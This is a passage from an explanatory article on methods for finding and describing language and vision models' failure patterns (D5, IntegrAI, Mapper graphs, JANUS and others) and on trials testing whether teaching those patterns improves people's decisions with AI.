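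Using a stronger model to write the descriptions also reduced the need to refine them. GPT-4's first drafts gave 81.1% accuracy on question types and 86.4% on news topics, better than GPT-3.5's refined descriptions on both. Refining GPT-4's drafts raised accuracy by 0.4 points on news topics but lowered it by 1.5 points on question types. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the quality of the group may now matter more than the number of refinements.

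DISCERN also includes a small user study, which is more relevant to teaching. In it, 24 online workers saw either a description of an error cluster or examples from it, then judged whether new texts belonged to the cluster. The texts from outside the cluster were chosen to resemble those inside it. Workers who saw descriptions were right 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those who saw examples. They were also slightly faster, taking 177 seconds instead of 185.

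If the workers were evenly split and each judged six texts, the difference is 57 right answers out of 72 against 45. That is encouraging for teaching in words, and it fits with the earlier finding that only half of participants could describe a region accurately themselves. However, the workers had the description or examples to refer to and knew they were looking for one kind of text. A chatbot user has to remember several descriptions and notice when one applies.

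### Skipping the clusters

All these methods describe groups that an algorithm has already formed. Stringham and colleagues also tested two methods that skip clustering and look directly for patterns in the errors.

In direct prompting, the simpler of the two methods, GPT-4o receives all the questions that the tested model got wrong and describes the kinds of question the model is likely to fail on. GPT-4o is told to write concise descriptions that together cover as many of the errors as possible, and to avoid vague words such as "complex" and "ambiguous". The prompt includes examples such as "requires addition with two-digit numbers". If the errors have nothing distinctive in common, GPT-4o can answer "None".

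Giving the model every error at once wouldn't have been practical with the GPT-3 that SEAL used. GPT-4o's roughly 390 errors on MathCAMPS would come to about 20,000 words at 50 words a problem, and only about 60 of them would fit within a limit of 4,000 tokens. Newer models can process the whole list, so they can find a pattern in questions that a clustering method would have put in different groups, such as unit conversions in both cooking and travel questions. They may still miss a pattern that appears in only a few of several hundred questions.

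Direct prompting also gives GPT-4o only the model's wrong answers, although GPT-4o's task is to identify the features that distinguish them from the right ones. In the dozen school questions from the start, the model missed three of the four equations and one of the four fraction sums. Given only those four errors, GPT-4o might reasonably suggest both "solving equations" and "adding and subtracting fractions", although the model got the other three fraction sums right.

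D5 avoids this by comparing two sets of texts. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues designed it for questions such as how patients' reports about two drugs differ (*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, 2023). Stringham and colleagues used the tested model's wrong answers as one set and its right answers as the other.

D5 first gives a language model a few random texts from each set, along with the user's goal, and asks for possible differences. The sets are often too large for one prompt, so it repeats this with other samples until it has 60 candidates. A second model then checks whether each candidate fits each text. The candidate's validity is

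V = share of wrong answers that fit − share of right answers that fit.

The original version discards a candidate unless a statistical test gives a probability below 0.001 that so large a difference would arise by chance. In the school example, "solving equations" fits three of the four wrong answers and one of the eight right ones, so its validity is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. "Adding and subtracting fractions" fits one of the four wrong answers and three of the eight right ones, which gives −0.125, so D5 would reject it. (A dozen questions are too few for the statistical test, but the calculation is the same for a thousand.)

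The check makes a large difference. Zhong and colleagues made 300 pairs of text collections with a known difference, such as more sports in one and more art in the other. They made the task deliberately difficult by adding a more obvious difference that was irrelevant to the goal, such as English in one and French in the other. With GPT-4 proposing candidates, D5's top choice after the check was right 27% of the time, compared with 8% for a random unchecked candidate.

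D5 can find patterns unrelated to topic. In one test, the researchers compared two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. D5 found that "an informal tone, such as slang or colloquial speech" was more common in the cases that only the first model got right. A person could recognize this tone in a new text, but clustering by subject would probably scatter such texts across many groups.

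The size of the difference was less certain. The automatic check gave this description a validity of 0.24, while human raters gave it 0.08. The automatic score was also higher for the other four discoveries that Zhong and colleagues discuss in detail. Part of the reason may be that D5 checks candidates on the same half of the data it used to propose them, while the human raters judged texts from the other half. Across all the discoveries that people rated, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.71. The check is therefore more useful for choosing between candidates than for telling users how often a model fails. Stringham and colleagues replaced the original checking model with GPT-4o, which may be more accurate.

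Like the error score used with Mapper graphs, validity favours broad descriptions. Here are three groups from the earlier example of a model that got 200 of 1,000 questions wrong.

| Description | Wrong answers that fit | Right answers that fit | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Complex problems" | 80% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Fractions | 15% | 7.5% | 0.075 |
| Dividing mixed numbers | 2% | 0.1% | 0.019 |

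A group's coverage is the share of wrong answers that fit its description, so its validity can't be higher than its coverage. Ranking the three groups by error ratio would reverse their order. A researcher who wants lessons worth teaching would do better to also calculate an error ratio for each description from D5's individual checks.

Rare patterns may never become candidates. If a pattern accounts for 2% of the errors and each prompt includes 25 wrong answers, a prompt has only a 9% chance of containing two or more examples of it. With ten such prompts, the chance that at least one does is about 60%. Clustering could group those examples beforehand, if the embeddings capture what they share. Stringham and colleagues also limited D5 to 20 candidates instead of 60, which left fewer chances to find a rare pattern.

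D5 sometimes describes the same pattern more than once. For one set of airline reviews, it reported both "the rude and unprofessional attitude of the staff" and "the staff being rude and unhelpful". A developer can ignore the duplicate, but if users can remember only five lessons, a repeat takes the place of one they don't already know.

Asking a language model to avoid vague words doesn't guarantee a specific description. One of Direct prompting's descriptions for fraction problems began "requires careful interpretation of word problems", which avoids the word "complex" but leaves the user to decide which problems need care. Giving the methods more information could make descriptions vaguer. When Stringham and colleagues added the tested model's step-by-step reasoning to its wrong answers, some descriptions became less about mathematical concepts and more about how complex the problems were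 or how many steps they took. Users may not know how many steps a problem takes until they have solved it.

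## How accurately the descriptions match the model's real failures

A description can be specific and still be wrong about the model. To see how often this happens, Stringham and colleagues ran four of the methods on models whose failure patterns they already knew. These patterns were the school subjects and MathCAMPS standards with an error ratio of at least 0.5. The methods received the questions and the model's results but not the subject or standard labels. If a method works, its descriptions should still match the labels of the known failure patterns.

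### Recovering known patterns

Two of the methods, Direct prompting and D5, use a language model to look for patterns in the errors. The other two, IntegrAI and Mapper graphs, first group the questions by their embeddings. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for all four. The tests covered five models on MathCAMPS, and GPT-3.5-turbo on the maths and health questions in MMLU.

Another language model, o3-mini, rated the match between each description and each known pattern from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The overall score, called recall, is an average over the known patterns:

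recall = (1/K) Σₖ maxⱼ s(dⱼ, pₖ)

Here K is the number of known patterns, and s(dⱼ, pₖ) is the rating of description j against pattern k. Only the highest-rated description for each known pattern counts. If the best ratings for two patterns are 4 and 3, recall is 3.5.

A person also rated the descriptions from Direct prompting to check o3-mini's ratings. The two sets of ratings differed by only 0.05 points on average. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.74 or 0.84, depending on how heavy the penalty is. Agreement was high, but the check covered only one method. IntegrAI writes its descriptions in a different style, with sentences that begin "The region focuses on", and o3-mini may not rate them as a person would.

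| Questions and model (known patterns) | Direct prompting | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathCAMPS, GPT-4o (1) | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5-turbo (5) | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Sonnet (7) | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Opus (4) | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Haiku (7) | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
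| MMLU maths, GPT-3.5-turbo (5) | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| MMLU health, GPT-3.5-turbo (2) | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| Lowest and highest score | 2.17–4.47 | 1.33–3.43 | 2.40–3.25 | 1.67–4.53 |

The last row also includes a second set of runs, in which the methods received the tested model's step-by-step reasoning as well as its wrong answers.

One of the known patterns was multiplying and dividing fractions. These descriptions of it show what the ratings mean in practice.

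| Rating | Description |
|---|---|
| 4 | "contains a mix of fractions and whole numbers in multiplication or division" |
| 3 | "requires careful interpretation of word problems involving sequential operations on fractions" |
| 2 | "requires operations involving complex fraction arithmetic, especially addition and subtraction" |

After reading the descriptions, Stringham and colleagues judged that those rated 4 are generally good enough to teach, those rated 3 often leave out something essential and can mislead, and those rated 2 are too inaccurate to be useful. The description rated 2 here could do harm, because a user who learned it would stop asking about adding fractions and keep asking about dividing them. A rating of 3 can also be too generous. IntegrAI's description of abstract algebra received a 3, although "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning" fits almost any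 hard maths question.

Only three of the 54 scores across both sets of runs reach 4, all for MMLU maths, the easiest case. Every maths subject there qualified as a failure pattern, so a method could score well just by listing the questions' topics, without working out which topics the model did badly on. On MathCAMPS, where at most seven of the 49 groups qualified, Direct prompting averaged 3.4 without the reasoning. The researchers conclude that it "nearly recovers the patterns accurately", which seems too favourable for MathCAMPS.

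The researchers had expected a single prominent pattern to be easier to find than several, but they found no such connection. Direct prompting scored 3.00 on GPT-4o's one pattern and 3.92 on Claude 3 Opus's four.

The ratings can also be too strict. The instructions to o3-mini give "Solving problems with fractions" as an example of a description that rates a 3 against the standard on arithmetic with fractions, because it doesn't mention the operations. But for Claude 3 Opus, whose known patterns were all about fractions, that short description might be the most useful lesson. The score measures how closely a description matches the wording of a school standard, which is only a rough measure of its usefulness.

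### Whether clustering is the weak link

Stringham and colleagues take the results as a sign that prompting works better than clustering embeddings. IntegrAI never scored above 3.25, and the researchers suggest that poor descriptions may partly explain why teaching people about GPT-3.5 failed.

The scores support the second point better than the first. In the six table rows with scores for all four methods, Direct prompting averages 3.68, Mapper graphs 3.25, D5 3.04 and IntegrAI 2.88. The two prompting methods, Direct prompting and D5, differ by about 0.6, while the prompting methods together average only 0.3 more than the embedding methods. Mapper graphs also have the highest single score, although 4.53 is hardly different from Direct prompting's 4.47.

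Direct prompting gives GPT-4o all the errors at once, while Mapper graphs cluster them first and use the same instructions to describe each group. Comparing the two methods therefore mainly shows the effect of clustering. Clustering raised the score for Claude 3 Sonnet from 2.86 to 3.62, but lowered it for GPT-3.5-turbo from 3.67 to 3.00 on MathCAMPS and from 3.50 to 1.67 on health questions. These are too few cases to tell when clustering helps.

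Besides running in a setting it wasn't built for, IntegrAI was limited by its minimum region size. Each region had to contain at least 3% of the questions, which is 147 problems on MathCAMPS, and the model had to get at least a third of them wrong. But a MathCAMPS group has only about 100 problems on average. In a group of that size right at the cutoff, the model gets 33 problems wrong. Adding 47 typical problems, of which GPT-3.5-turbo gets 13% wrong, brings the total to about 39 wrong answers out of 147, or 27%, which is too low. IntegrAI could therefore normally report such a pattern only by merging it with another weak group. A merged region would tend to get a broad description, like the ones IntegrAI produced.

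The small margins of error in the published scores come from running o3-mini three times on the same descriptions, so they measure only how consistently it rates them. They don't include how much the descriptions would change if someone ran a method again. Where a model has only one or two known patterns, a single different description could move the score by half a point or more.

The researchers also told D5 and IntegrAI how many patterns to find, a number nobody knows outside a test like this. They kept at most that many groups from Mapper graphs. Only one of the two versions of the direct prompting instructions gives the number.

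Recall is also a weak measure of lessons because it doesn't penalize false descriptions. A method that writes five good descriptions and 45 false ones gets the same recall as a method that writes only the five good ones, but users would have to learn all 50. Limiting the number of descriptions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It is unclear whether the paper calculates recall this way, because its worked example takes the best match for each description instead of for each known pattern. With that calculation, false descriptions do lower the score, but five descriptions of the same pattern could get full marks while leaving out the other four patterns.

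Zeng and colleagues used a score that penalizes both mistakes when they tested whether EvalTree could find weaknesses they had planted. They compared the held-out questions that touch a planted weakness with the held-out questions that fit the method's descriptions, and calculated

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the fitting questions that touch a planted weakness, and R is the share of the questions touching a planted weakness that fit a description. Suppose 100 questions touch a planted weakness, and a method's descriptions fit 150 questions, including 75 of those 100. P is 0.5, R is 0.75 and F1 is 0.6. If the method adds a false description that fits another 150 questions, P falls to 0.25 and F1 to 0.375.

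EvalTree, which clusters embeddings, beat TextDiff, a prompting method and forerunner of D5, on this measure. This is further evidence that clustering itself is not the problem. What researchers embed may matter more, since EvalTree embeds the skill a question needs, while IntegrAI embedded the question. Neither study compares EvalTree with Direct prompting, which would be the most useful comparison.

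The poor results of the recovery test make bad descriptions a likely cause of the teaching failure in 2023, because a method that finds known patterns this poorly probably didn't do much better in the original trial. They don't settle the cause, because the test scored newly written descriptions, not the ones that Mozannar and colleagues had taught.

### Testing people's descriptions on more images

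A more direct test is to find other inputs that fit a description and measure whether the model does worse on them. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, did this for a program that detects objects in everyday photographs. People wrote the descriptions, so the results don't depend on how well a language model writes.

The researchers chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each one they made four groups of photographs with each of three methods, 60 groups in all. The first method was Domino, and the second was PlaneSpot, which takes its embeddings from inside the detector instead of from CLIP. PlaneSpot adds the detector's confidence as an extra coordinate, fits a mixture of groups much as Domino does, and returns the groups with the highest product of error rate and number of errors. The third method picked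 photographs at random from those where the detector had missed the object.

Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each looked at 12 groups of photographs, without knowing which method had made them. For each group, they saw the top 20 photographs, with the detector's errors marked in red. They described the kind of photograph on which the detector does badly and marked which of the 20 fitted their description. Three students saw each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

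To test a description, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank other photographs of the same object by how well they matched it. They checked the top 80 by hand and kept up to 40 that fit. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on 100 typical photographs of the object. They dropped 44 descriptions for which they couldn't find 15 matching photographs, leaving 136, so the results apply mainly to fairly common kinds of photograph.

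They repeated the analysis with two other ways of checking.

| Share of descriptions that were correct | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with 100 typical photographs | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Compared with all photographs of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| As above, with a different search for matches | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

The ranking is the same in every version of the analysis, and Domino always beats random errors by a statistically significant margin, but PlaneSpot doesn't. Algorithms can therefore help people see where a model fails, but in the main analysis about a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino's groups and about half of those based on PlaneSpot's were wrong.

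The percentages are much less certain than the order. The detector found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 most typical broccoli photographs but only 58% of all of them. If it finds the broccoli in 60% of the photographs that fit some description, the description is correct when compared with the typical photographs, since 60% is 28 points lower, but wrong when compared with all of them, since 60% is 2 points higher. The comparison with all photographs is probably more relevant to users, because people don't take only typical ones.

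Part of Domino's lead may also come from the test itself, because Domino groups photographs by their CLIP embeddings and all three versions of the check used CLIP to find matches. The matches also came from the same set of photographs that the algorithms had searched, so some of the photographs behind a description could also have been counted as evidence for it. Individual verdicts are imprecise too, because with only 15 matching photographs, a measured accuracy near 50% could easily be 25 points too high or too low.

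The students found the algorithms' groups easier to describe than random errors. On average their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 photographs, compared with 9 for random errors. In this study, this coherence was not a sign that a group was a real weakness, though researchers had often treated it as one. For Domino and PlaneSpot together, the correlation between the number of fitting photographs and the drop in accuracy was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions from these two methods.

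People also often described the same group of photographs differently. All three students gave the same description, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three differed for 30%. The count was lenient, because it treated two descriptions as the same if either of two annotators did. At least one annotator matched 48 pairs of descriptions, but both matched only 26.

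Some groups may contain more than one kind of photograph. In an early trial, students could write whatever they liked and often joined two descriptions, as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". The main study allowed only one description, so each student had to choose. A language model that describes such a group also has to choose, and a single run doesn't show that it could have chosen a different description.

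### How a search makes an ordinary group look weak

Johnson and colleagues suggest that coherent groups can be misleading because the algorithms look for groups with many errors. The algorithms may therefore return the photographs of a given kind that the model does worst on, even when the model does no worse than usual on that kind as a whole.

Suppose a detector misses the object in 150 of 1,000 photographs, or 15%. A hundred of the photographs show snow, and the detector misses the object in 15 of those, its usual rate. An algorithm searching for errors returns 20 snowy photographs, including all 15 misses.

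| Photographs | Missed | Found | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 snowy ones returned | 15 | 5 | 3.00 |
| All 100 snowy ones | 15 | 85 | 0.18 |
| All 1,000 | 150 | 850 | 0.18 |

Snow has nothing to do with the detector's errors, even though "photographs with snow" is a clear description that fits all 20 photographs and that people agree on. A user who stopped relying on the detector in snow would avoid 15 errors but lose 85 right answers, the same ratio as if they ignored the detector altogether.

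Rewriting the description doesn't solve this, because DISCERN only tests whether the description fits the group, and the group was already unrepresentative. A description passes if it fits over 80% of the examples inside the group and under 20% of those outside. "Photographs with snow" passes easily because it fits all 20 inside and 80 of the 980 outside, or 8%.

D5's check would catch the mistake because it also uses the photographs the model got right. Snow appears in 15 of the 150 missed photographs and 85 of the 850 others, which is 10% of each, so the description's validity is zero. Direct prompting would miss the mistake because it uses only the errors.

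A search that reports every group in full can also mislead, because it looks at so many groups. Suppose a model gets 15% of questions wrong whatever the topic, and researchers divide 1,000 questions into 50 topics of 20 each. A topic reaches an error ratio of 0.5 if the model gets at least 7 of its 20 questions wrong. The chance of that is only 2.2% for any one topic but about 67% for at least one of the 50, so the researchers would probably find a "failure pattern" that doesn't exist.

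Medical researchers have the same problem when they search a clinical trial for patients who respond unusually well or badly to a drug. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) calls it "the winner's curse of subgroup search". A subgroup stands out partly because its patients really differ and partly by luck, so the measured effect tends to be too extreme. An ordinary margin of error is also too narrow because it doesn't account for the search. One remedy is to correct the estimate and widen the margin. This makes sense in medicine, where another trial could take years, but more test questions for a language model are much easier to get.

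### Testing each description on fresh inputs

Researchers can deal with both problems by writing the description first, then measuring the error rate on newly collected inputs that fit it and were not used in the search. In the snow example, they would find about 15 misses in 100 new snowy photographs and drop the description. In the example with 50 topics, a topic that looked bad by luck would have only a 2.2% chance of looking equally bad on 20 new questions.

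Zeng and colleagues tested descriptions of language models' weaknesses on mathematics problems and real requests to chatbots. They set some questions aside, found weaknesses using the rest, and had a language model decide which of the held-out questions called for each skill described. The tested models consistently did worse on questions matched to EvalTree's weaknesses than on those matched to TextDiff's or QualEval's, even though TextDiff had the advantage of choosing its final list with the same matching procedure.

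Their other test on new questions used embeddings to place each question in the tree, so it shows whether a cluster predicts errors. Matching questions to the description tests whether the description itself predicts errors, and the description is all that a user sees. A language model may not match questions to descriptions the way a person would, but the check would at least catch a poor description like "photographs with snow".

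Researchers working on classifiers have proposed similar safeguards. *SubROC* (2025) splits the data in two, searches one part for weak subgroups, and tests them on the other. It compares each subgroup's score with the scores of 1,000 random subsets of the same size and label mix, then adjusts for the number of subgroups tested.

*GH-ESD* (2025), a method for image models, ranks inputs by how closely they fit a description and keeps the description only if errors become more common as the fit improves. For snow, the miss rate would stay near 15% from the least snowy photographs to the most, so the method would reject the description. Ranking works best for features that come in degrees and adds little for those that are either present or absent, such as a mixed number in a sum.

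*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) is the most detailed study of such checks on a language model. Its procedure, JANUS, requires researchers to fix a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, before they look at the errors. JANUS measures how much the error rate differs between questions with and without each property on one part of the data. It then shuffles the yes and no labels at random to see how large a difference chance alone can produce. If a property's difference stands out from the shuffled results, JANUS tests the property again on a second part of the data, where the difference must be in the same direction and at least 10 percentage points.

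The first test of JANUS used 160 questions built to contain a weakness. Each question asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a project's code in a set of linked tables. The model got 65% of the questions wrong when this took three lookups and 7.5% wrong when it took one. JANUS confirmed this pattern, with a difference in error rate of 67 percentage points in the first part of the data and 48 in the second. It also confirmed five other patterns, four of which were variations on the first. One pattern's difference grew instead, from 27 points to 42, so a single retest is also subject to luck.

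JANUS confirmed no pattern in the model's errors on samples from two public benchmarks, but the samples, of 150 and 115 questions, may have been too small to reveal one. Repantis and colleagues ran simulations with samples of these sizes. When a property raised the error rate by 15 points, JANUS confirmed it less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points for one benchmark and 46 for the other before JANUS confirmed it in 80% of simulations.

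These figures matter for teaching because most patterns worth teaching involve smaller differences in error rate than that. In the earlier example of a model that got 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, the error rate was 33% for fractions and 19% for everything else, a difference of about 15 points. A check on a small sample would nearly always reject that pattern, even though it is real.

A second check also lets some false patterns through. The researchers shuffled the errors at random, so any pattern JANUS found had to be false. On one benchmark's setup, with 41 candidate properties, at least one false pattern passed the first stage 23% of the time and both stages 8.5% of the time. A standard statistical correction for testing many candidates, followed by the same second check, cut the 8.5% rate to 1.4%. It also confirmed the same six patterns on the linked tables, so researchers may not need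 a special procedure if they hold back some data.

The number of fresh questions needed to test a description depends on how weak the model is on them. If the model's overall error rate is 20% and its true error rate on matching questions is one in three, a simple test on about 80 matching questions will detect the difference four times out of five. Testing seven lessons would take about 560 questions. An existing benchmark may not have 80 unused questions about dividing mixed numbers, but a language model can write them, and a computer can check the answers.

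ProbeLLM writes new questions and verifies the answers with web searches and Python programs, so it already has most of what is needed to test its descriptions on new questions. But Huang and colleagues had people judge each description against the failures in the same group. A description could pass that check even if it also fit many questions the model answers correctly. A better test would have the question writer work from the description alone, without seeing which questions the model had failed, and would count right answers as well as wrong ones.

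## Whether teaching improves people's decisions with the model

An accurate description of a failure pattern is useful only if people learn it, notice when it applies and make better decisions as a result. The most direct evidence comes from a 2022 trial in which people wrote their own descriptions, and from two 2023 trials in which IntegrAI supplied them.

### What a lesson looks like

In the 2023 traffic-light trial, participants first practised on a few clear road photographs without help. Mozannar and colleagues then blurred the photographs, introduced the detector and showed participants a card describing its training data and purpose, its overall accuracy (78%) and people's (72%). The card also listed the detector's accuracy on a few kinds of photograph, including 90% on those with more than five traffic lights, 62% on those with one to four and 86% on those with none. These figures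 are hard to use, because someone who knows how many traffic lights are in the picture doesn't need the detector. The researchers listed the kinds of photograph where accuracy differed significantly from the average, but they didn't correct for the number of kinds they had checked, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Participants then took ten lessons, one for each region that IntegrAI had found. In each lesson, they judged an example and got feedback. They then saw a description of the region, a recommendation to use or ignore the detector there, a gallery of similar photographs, and how accurate people and the detector were in that region.

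The lessons about GPT-3.5 worked the same way and used multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one lesson, the participant answered a marketing question and then saw a recommendation to rely on the model for marketing. GPT-3.5 got 92% of the questions in that region right, while people got 40%.

The second pass repeated only the lessons participants had answered incorrectly, so it could miss some bad decisions about when to rely on the detector. Someone who used the detector in a region where they should have ignored it would not see the lesson again if the detector happened to be right.

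### When people write their own lessons

In the 2022 trial, participants had to describe each region themselves. Mozannar and colleagues used HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from two Wikipedia passages. They deleted one helpful sentence from each pair of passages, so people couldn't always work out the answer and had a reason to use the AI.

The researchers found only a few small weaknesses in a real question-answering model, so they simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics, including plants, films and soccer, and always wrong on the others. These patterns are much clearer than a real language model's, but they let the researchers check whether each participant had learned the right lesson.

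Participants worked through nine examples, each from a different topic. After each one they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two related questions and the ten most important words in the region. They then wrote a sentence about when to trust the AI. Their sentences stayed on the screen during a test of 15 questions, of which the AI got seven right and eight wrong. They could answer each question themselves or leave it to the AI without seeing its answer first. A second group had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding. Each group had 50 people.

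The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

| | Untaught | Taught | Taught, accurate lessons | Taught, inaccurate lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 57.6 | 58.2 | 62.8 | 53.5 |
| Answers left to the AI | 57.8 | 50.7 | 53.4 | 50.0 |
| People's own answers | 57.6 | 67.6 | 73.9 | 60.6 |
| Share of questions left to the AI | 48.9% | 55.2% | 53.3% | 58.9% |

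Twenty-five of the 50 taught participants wrote accurate lessons, such as "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants." Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow or about something other than the topic. One concluded that the AI was bad at comparing release dates, when it was bad at questions about films in general. The remaining 11 wrote irrelevant lessons. A third group of 50 studied examples that the researchers had chosen with LIME, a tool that highlights the words behind an AI's answer. Only 14 of them wrote accurate lessons.

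People with accurate lessons scored 9 points higher than people with inaccurate ones, a significant difference. The lessons may not have caused it, because people who read carefully enough to spot the topic may also be better at answering questions. The scores give some reason to suspect this. The AI alone scored 46.7, so someone who left questions to it at random would average 46.7 on those questions. People with accurate lessons averaged 53.4, with a margin of error of 6.7, but would have scored close to 100 if they had followed their lessons perfectly. They often didn't apply the right rule, even though they had written it themselves and could see it on the screen.

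The taught group as a whole did about as well as the untaught group, who had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer. As a rough estimate from the table, taught participants accepted about half of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 39% for untaught participants. The taught group left 55.2% of the questions to the AI, and about 49% of those answers were wrong, so they accepted wrong answers on 27% of all questions, out of the 53% that the AI got wrong. The gap between the groups may exist because untaught participants could reject an answer that looked wrong, so the trial doesn't show that teaching increases overreliance, though it also gives no sign that teaching reduces it.

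### The 2023 results

In the 2023 trials, participants no longer had to find the pattern themselves. Each condition had about 50 people recruited online, who judged 20 photographs or answered 15 questions. During the test, some groups also saw IntegrAI's recommendation and description whenever an item fell within one of its regions. The table shows accuracy with standard errors.

| | Traffic lights | MMLU |
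|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% ± 0.7 | 72.9% ± 0.6 |
| People alone | 78.5% ± 1.7 | 52.8% ± 2.2 |
| People with the model, no lessons | 77.2% ± 1.4 | 75.0% ± 1.7 |
| With lessons | 82.6% ± 1.3 | 74.4% ± 1.7 |
| With lessons and recommendations | 79.9% ± 1.4 | 73.7% ± 1.8 |
| With recommendations only | 81.4% ± 1.8 | 69.8% ± 1.8 |
| With practice on Domino's regions | 80.4% ± 1.4 | not tested |

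Lessons raised accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, or about one more correct photograph in every 20. After correction for the number of comparisons, the p-value was 0.042. The standard errors show how large the true gain might be. For two separate groups, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

which here is √(1.4² + 1.3²), or about 1.9 points. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice that, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 2 points to 9. Without lessons, people did no better with the detector than they did alone. With lessons, they beat both their unaided accuracy and the detector's, though the lead over unaided people is within the margin of error.

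It is less clear that IntegrAI's regions caused the improvement. Another group practised on examples from regions that Domino had found, and reached 80.4%. The gap between the two groups is 2.2 points, with a 95% range from −1.5 to 5.9, so the trial doesn't establish that IntegrAI's regions are better to teach than Domino's. The Domino group's gain over people without lessons was not significant, which Mozannar and colleagues take as evidence that familiarity with the task doesn't explain IntegrAI's success. But a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other don't show that the gains differ.

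IntegrAI's lead, if real, could also come from either better regions or fuller lessons, because the comparison changed both. The Domino group answered examples and got feedback, but saw no descriptions, recommendations or galleries. They were still 3.2 points more accurate than people without lessons, so practice with feedback may account for much of the benefit. This seems quite likely, because IntegrAI's descriptions for this trial were so vague and overlapping. A useful control group would practise on randomly chosen photographs with the same feedback.

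On MMLU, accuracy was 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them. The standard error of that difference is 2.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 4. The trial found no benefit, but a moderate one is still possible. The trial would have needed about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gain.

Stringham and colleagues set out to explain why teaching had worked for one task and not the other, but part of that difference may be chance. The effect of lessons was 6.0 points larger on the traffic lights than on MMLU, with a margin of error of 6.0 points.

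Showing recommendations during the test, without any lessons, lowered MMLU accuracy by 5.2 points and added about 6 seconds per question. The drop in accuracy was not significant after correction (p = 0.101). On the traffic-light task, recommendations alone raised accuracy by 4.2 points, but this gain was also not significant. Lessons therefore have no proven advantage over recommendations on the traffic-light task, but they may have one on MMLU.

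### Accuracy and overreliance

Team accuracy can improve even as overreliance gets worse. Suppose a lesson leads someone to use the detector's answer on nine more photographs out of 100. The detector is right on seven that the person would have got wrong, and wrong on two that the person would have got right. The person's accuracy rises by 5 percentage points, about as much as in the trial, because the lesson reduces underreliance more than it increases overreliance.

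Something like this may have happened in the traffic-light trial. People pressed the button to use the detector's answer on 16.5% of photographs without lessons and 25.5% with them. The increase is uncertain (its 95% range is about 0 to 18 points), but it doesn't suggest that people became more wary. On MMLU the share stayed near 40%.

Measuring overreliance requires knowing how often people accepted the model's answer when it was wrong. Mozannar and colleagues don't report this in the paper or its appendices, but they could easily calculate it for the traffic lights. Because the question was yes-or-no, anyone who answered wrongly when the detector was wrong gave the same answer as the detector. People's error rate on the photographs the detector got wrong is therefore the rate at which they agreed with its wrong answers.

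That would be a better measure than the button. The instructions told participants not to press it if they had reached the same answer without the detector's help. Some people may have followed this instruction carefully while others pressed the button whenever they agreed with the detector.

People who use the model more do not necessarily make better decisions. When participants who had been taught also saw recommendations during the traffic-light test, they used the detector's answer on 66.5% of photographs. Their accuracy was 79.9%, close to the detector's own. The same group was 82.6% accurate without recommendations.

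At the end of the trial, Mozannar and colleagues asked people how they had decided when to rely on the detector, and used GPT-4 to summarize the replies. Participants who had been taught more often described using it when they were unsure, for example because a photograph was unclear or an object was far away. The analysis was informal, but if it is right, people may have mainly learned a general lesson about when they needed help, rather than the ten descriptions.

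### Why lessons made no difference with GPT-3.5

Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the MMLU result, one of which is that people were much less accurate than the model (52.8% against 72.9%). People that far behind can do well by using the model's answer almost every time, so they need lessons less.

There was still room for improvement. If people's mistakes had nothing to do with the model's, there would be about 14 questions in every 100 that the person would get right alone and the model would get wrong. Someone who could spot all 14 would beat the model's accuracy by 14 points. However, lessons about whole subjects can't pick out individual questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy was below 50% in three of the trial's 14 subjects: machine learning, moral scenarios and global facts. It averaged 43% there, and the card put people's average at 50%. If people were equally accurate in every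 subject, ignoring the model in those three would improve on always using it by only

3/14 × (50 − 43) = 1.5 points.

A trial would need about 1,000 people per group to detect a gain that small. The gap in accuracy is therefore a good explanation for why subject-level lessons helped the average participant so little. This explanation applies less well to specialists, who might be much more accurate than the model in their own field.

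The researchers also suggest that the model's one-sentence explanations already gave people reason to doubt some wrong answers, even without a lesson. In one case GPT-3.5 wrote that the options didn't provide a clear answer, and in another that the question didn't specify which president. The paper gives only a few examples, though, and doesn't report how many wrong answers came with such a warning.

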